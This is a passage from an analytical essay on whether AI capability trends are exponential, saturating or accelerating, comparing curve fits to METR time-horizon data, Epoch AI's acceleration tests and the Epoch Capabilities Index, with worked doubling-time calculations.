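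The S-curve fitted much better than METR's exponential curve by Ge and colleagues' measure, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But they measured errors in minutes, so the few models with the longest horizons dominated the result. A model with a horizon of a few seconds contributes almost nothing, even if a curve gets its horizon wrong by a factor of three. Ge and colleagues also chose the S-curve to minimise this error, while METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. They acknowledged that the two fits were not directly comparable, and that they had tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

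The later release of Claude Opus 4.6 was strong evidence against the S-curve. A curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. On the original tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. Doubling these figures puts the curve's ceiling between three and four hours. METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on the preprint. After a correction in March, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours. The revised tasks account for some of the gap. They raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it only to about five hours.

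Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic capabilities by another for reasoning, the skill of working through a problem in steps before answering. In that model, reasoning reaches its inflection point in June 2026, so Claude Opus 4.6 does not refute it. They meant both curves to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to serve as rigorous forecasts. METR partly agrees about S-curves, noting that the early part of one looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

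*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, makes the case for fragility more convincingly. It models each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, then compares four shapes for the growth of ability over time. All four fitted the revised data about equally well, and their scores for predicting left-out data were too close to show which was best. The table shows when the 50% time horizon would reach one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals.

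| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth in horizons) | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031–Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

On the linear assumption, the doubling time is 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. That interval leaves out uncertainty about the choice of curve, which moves the central estimate of when the time horizon reaches 125 years by more than two and a half years, or leaves no such date. The intervals are also too narrow because the reanalysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known, a limitation noted in the paper.

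A METR researcher replied that adding models going back to 2019 would probably rule out some of the curves. When the author added them, all four curves still fit about equally well. None of these smooth curves could reproduce a visible bend in the data around the middle of 2024. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The data hardly changed the prior belief about that date, so they contained almost no information about it.

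### Epoch AI tests for acceleration

Comparing curves on later data is a better test than comparing how well they fit past data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves this way, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity. It used four measures of AI capability: METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

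Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date and measured its errors over the following six months. It then added the next observation and repeated the process. It also left out observations one at a time to see how much the ranking of the curves depended on individual models.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines described the trend best, one for models trained to reason and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the WeirdML index, a single straight line predicted best.

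Epoch AI's broad conclusions held when it repeated the analysis with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead of only those that set records. They also held when it used daily values interpolated between records, so that a burst of frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

The three measures that agree are weaker evidence than three independent experiments, because they cover many of the same models and all lean towards programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated on these subjects, partly because computers can check the answers and the results can be used as feedback in training. WeirdML might show no acceleration because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. But it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

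Epoch AI could not determine the shape of the acceleration either, because several other upward-bending curves also predicted well. This fits the LessWrong reanalysis. There is good evidence that the pace increased in 2024, but much less evidence about whether it is still increasing.

### Large errors in each point, small errors in the slope

METR defends its trend mainly by arguing that horizons have grown so much that even large errors hardly affect the slope. In a note on the limits of its method, METR says it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

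A rough calculation supports this. GPT-2 came out in February 2019 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 2,366 days later. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes on the revised tasks. If GPT-2's was three seconds, the horizon doubled about 12.1 times, or once every 196 days. If it was half a second, the horizon doubled once every 162 days. A sixfold error in GPT-2's horizon therefore changes the estimated doubling time by less than a fifth, even with only two data points, and would matter less with a line fitted to many models.

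The defence is weaker for short trends. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on the revised tasks. The table shows how both calculations change if GPT-5's horizon is wrong by a factor of two.

| Period | Doubling time (days) | If GPT-5's horizon is twice as long | If it is half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-5 | 196 | 181 | 214 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 83 | 70 | 102 |

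In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the defence more thoroughly in November by allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A consistent error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

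This is good evidence that horizons have grown roughly exponentially and that the slope is about right, but it does not rule out errors that vary with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the measured doubling time. METR raises a similar concern in its note, because most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be wrong about how much progress accelerated in 2025. Even a perfectly measured slope would not show whether growth will continue at the same pace.

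### One release above the trend

In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, Cotra judged it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours.

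That increase was faster than either of METR's trends. A doubling time of 196 days would have brought the horizon to 6.5 hours, and one of 89 days to 9 hours. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both figures, so the release was weak evidence that the pace had changed again. It was still a good reason for Cotra to raise a forecast for December, since the horizon was already halfway to the forecast value.

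A similar problem affects METR's more recent conclusion, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the public evidence came from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for this speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

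METR's chart included some unreleased models, but they may not add much independent evidence. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) inferred from matching dates that two of them were versions of models Anthropic had also released. dprkay redrew the chart with different subsets of models and found that it was also fitted well by a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

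The public Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so it can compare models that took different tests. The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

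Suppose a new model scores 174 on this index when the previous high was 169. That five-point gain is a quarter of the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If the index had been rising by 14 points a year, it would normally take a little over four months to rise five points.

One such score can refute a claim that AI has reached a ceiling below 174, if the measurement is sound. It cannot show that progress has accelerated, because a chance deviation, a one-off jump or a faster pace could each have produced it. A matching score from another company's model a week later would make a fluke less likely, but two models released so close together would provide almost no information about the rate of progress.

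Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a note in which METR researchers reported that neither the real index nor MCI showed a break in its trend in early December 2026. OpenAI's figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, did show one. To explain the difference, the researchers suggested that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, but only as a hypothesis.

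Later releases can help distinguish a one-off jump from a faster pace of progress. In the invented case, suppose the score of 174 was three points above a trend line rising 14 points a year. After a one-off jump, new frontier models would stay about three points above that line. If the pace had instead doubled from that release onward, they would be about 6.5 points above the line after three months and 17 points above it after a year.
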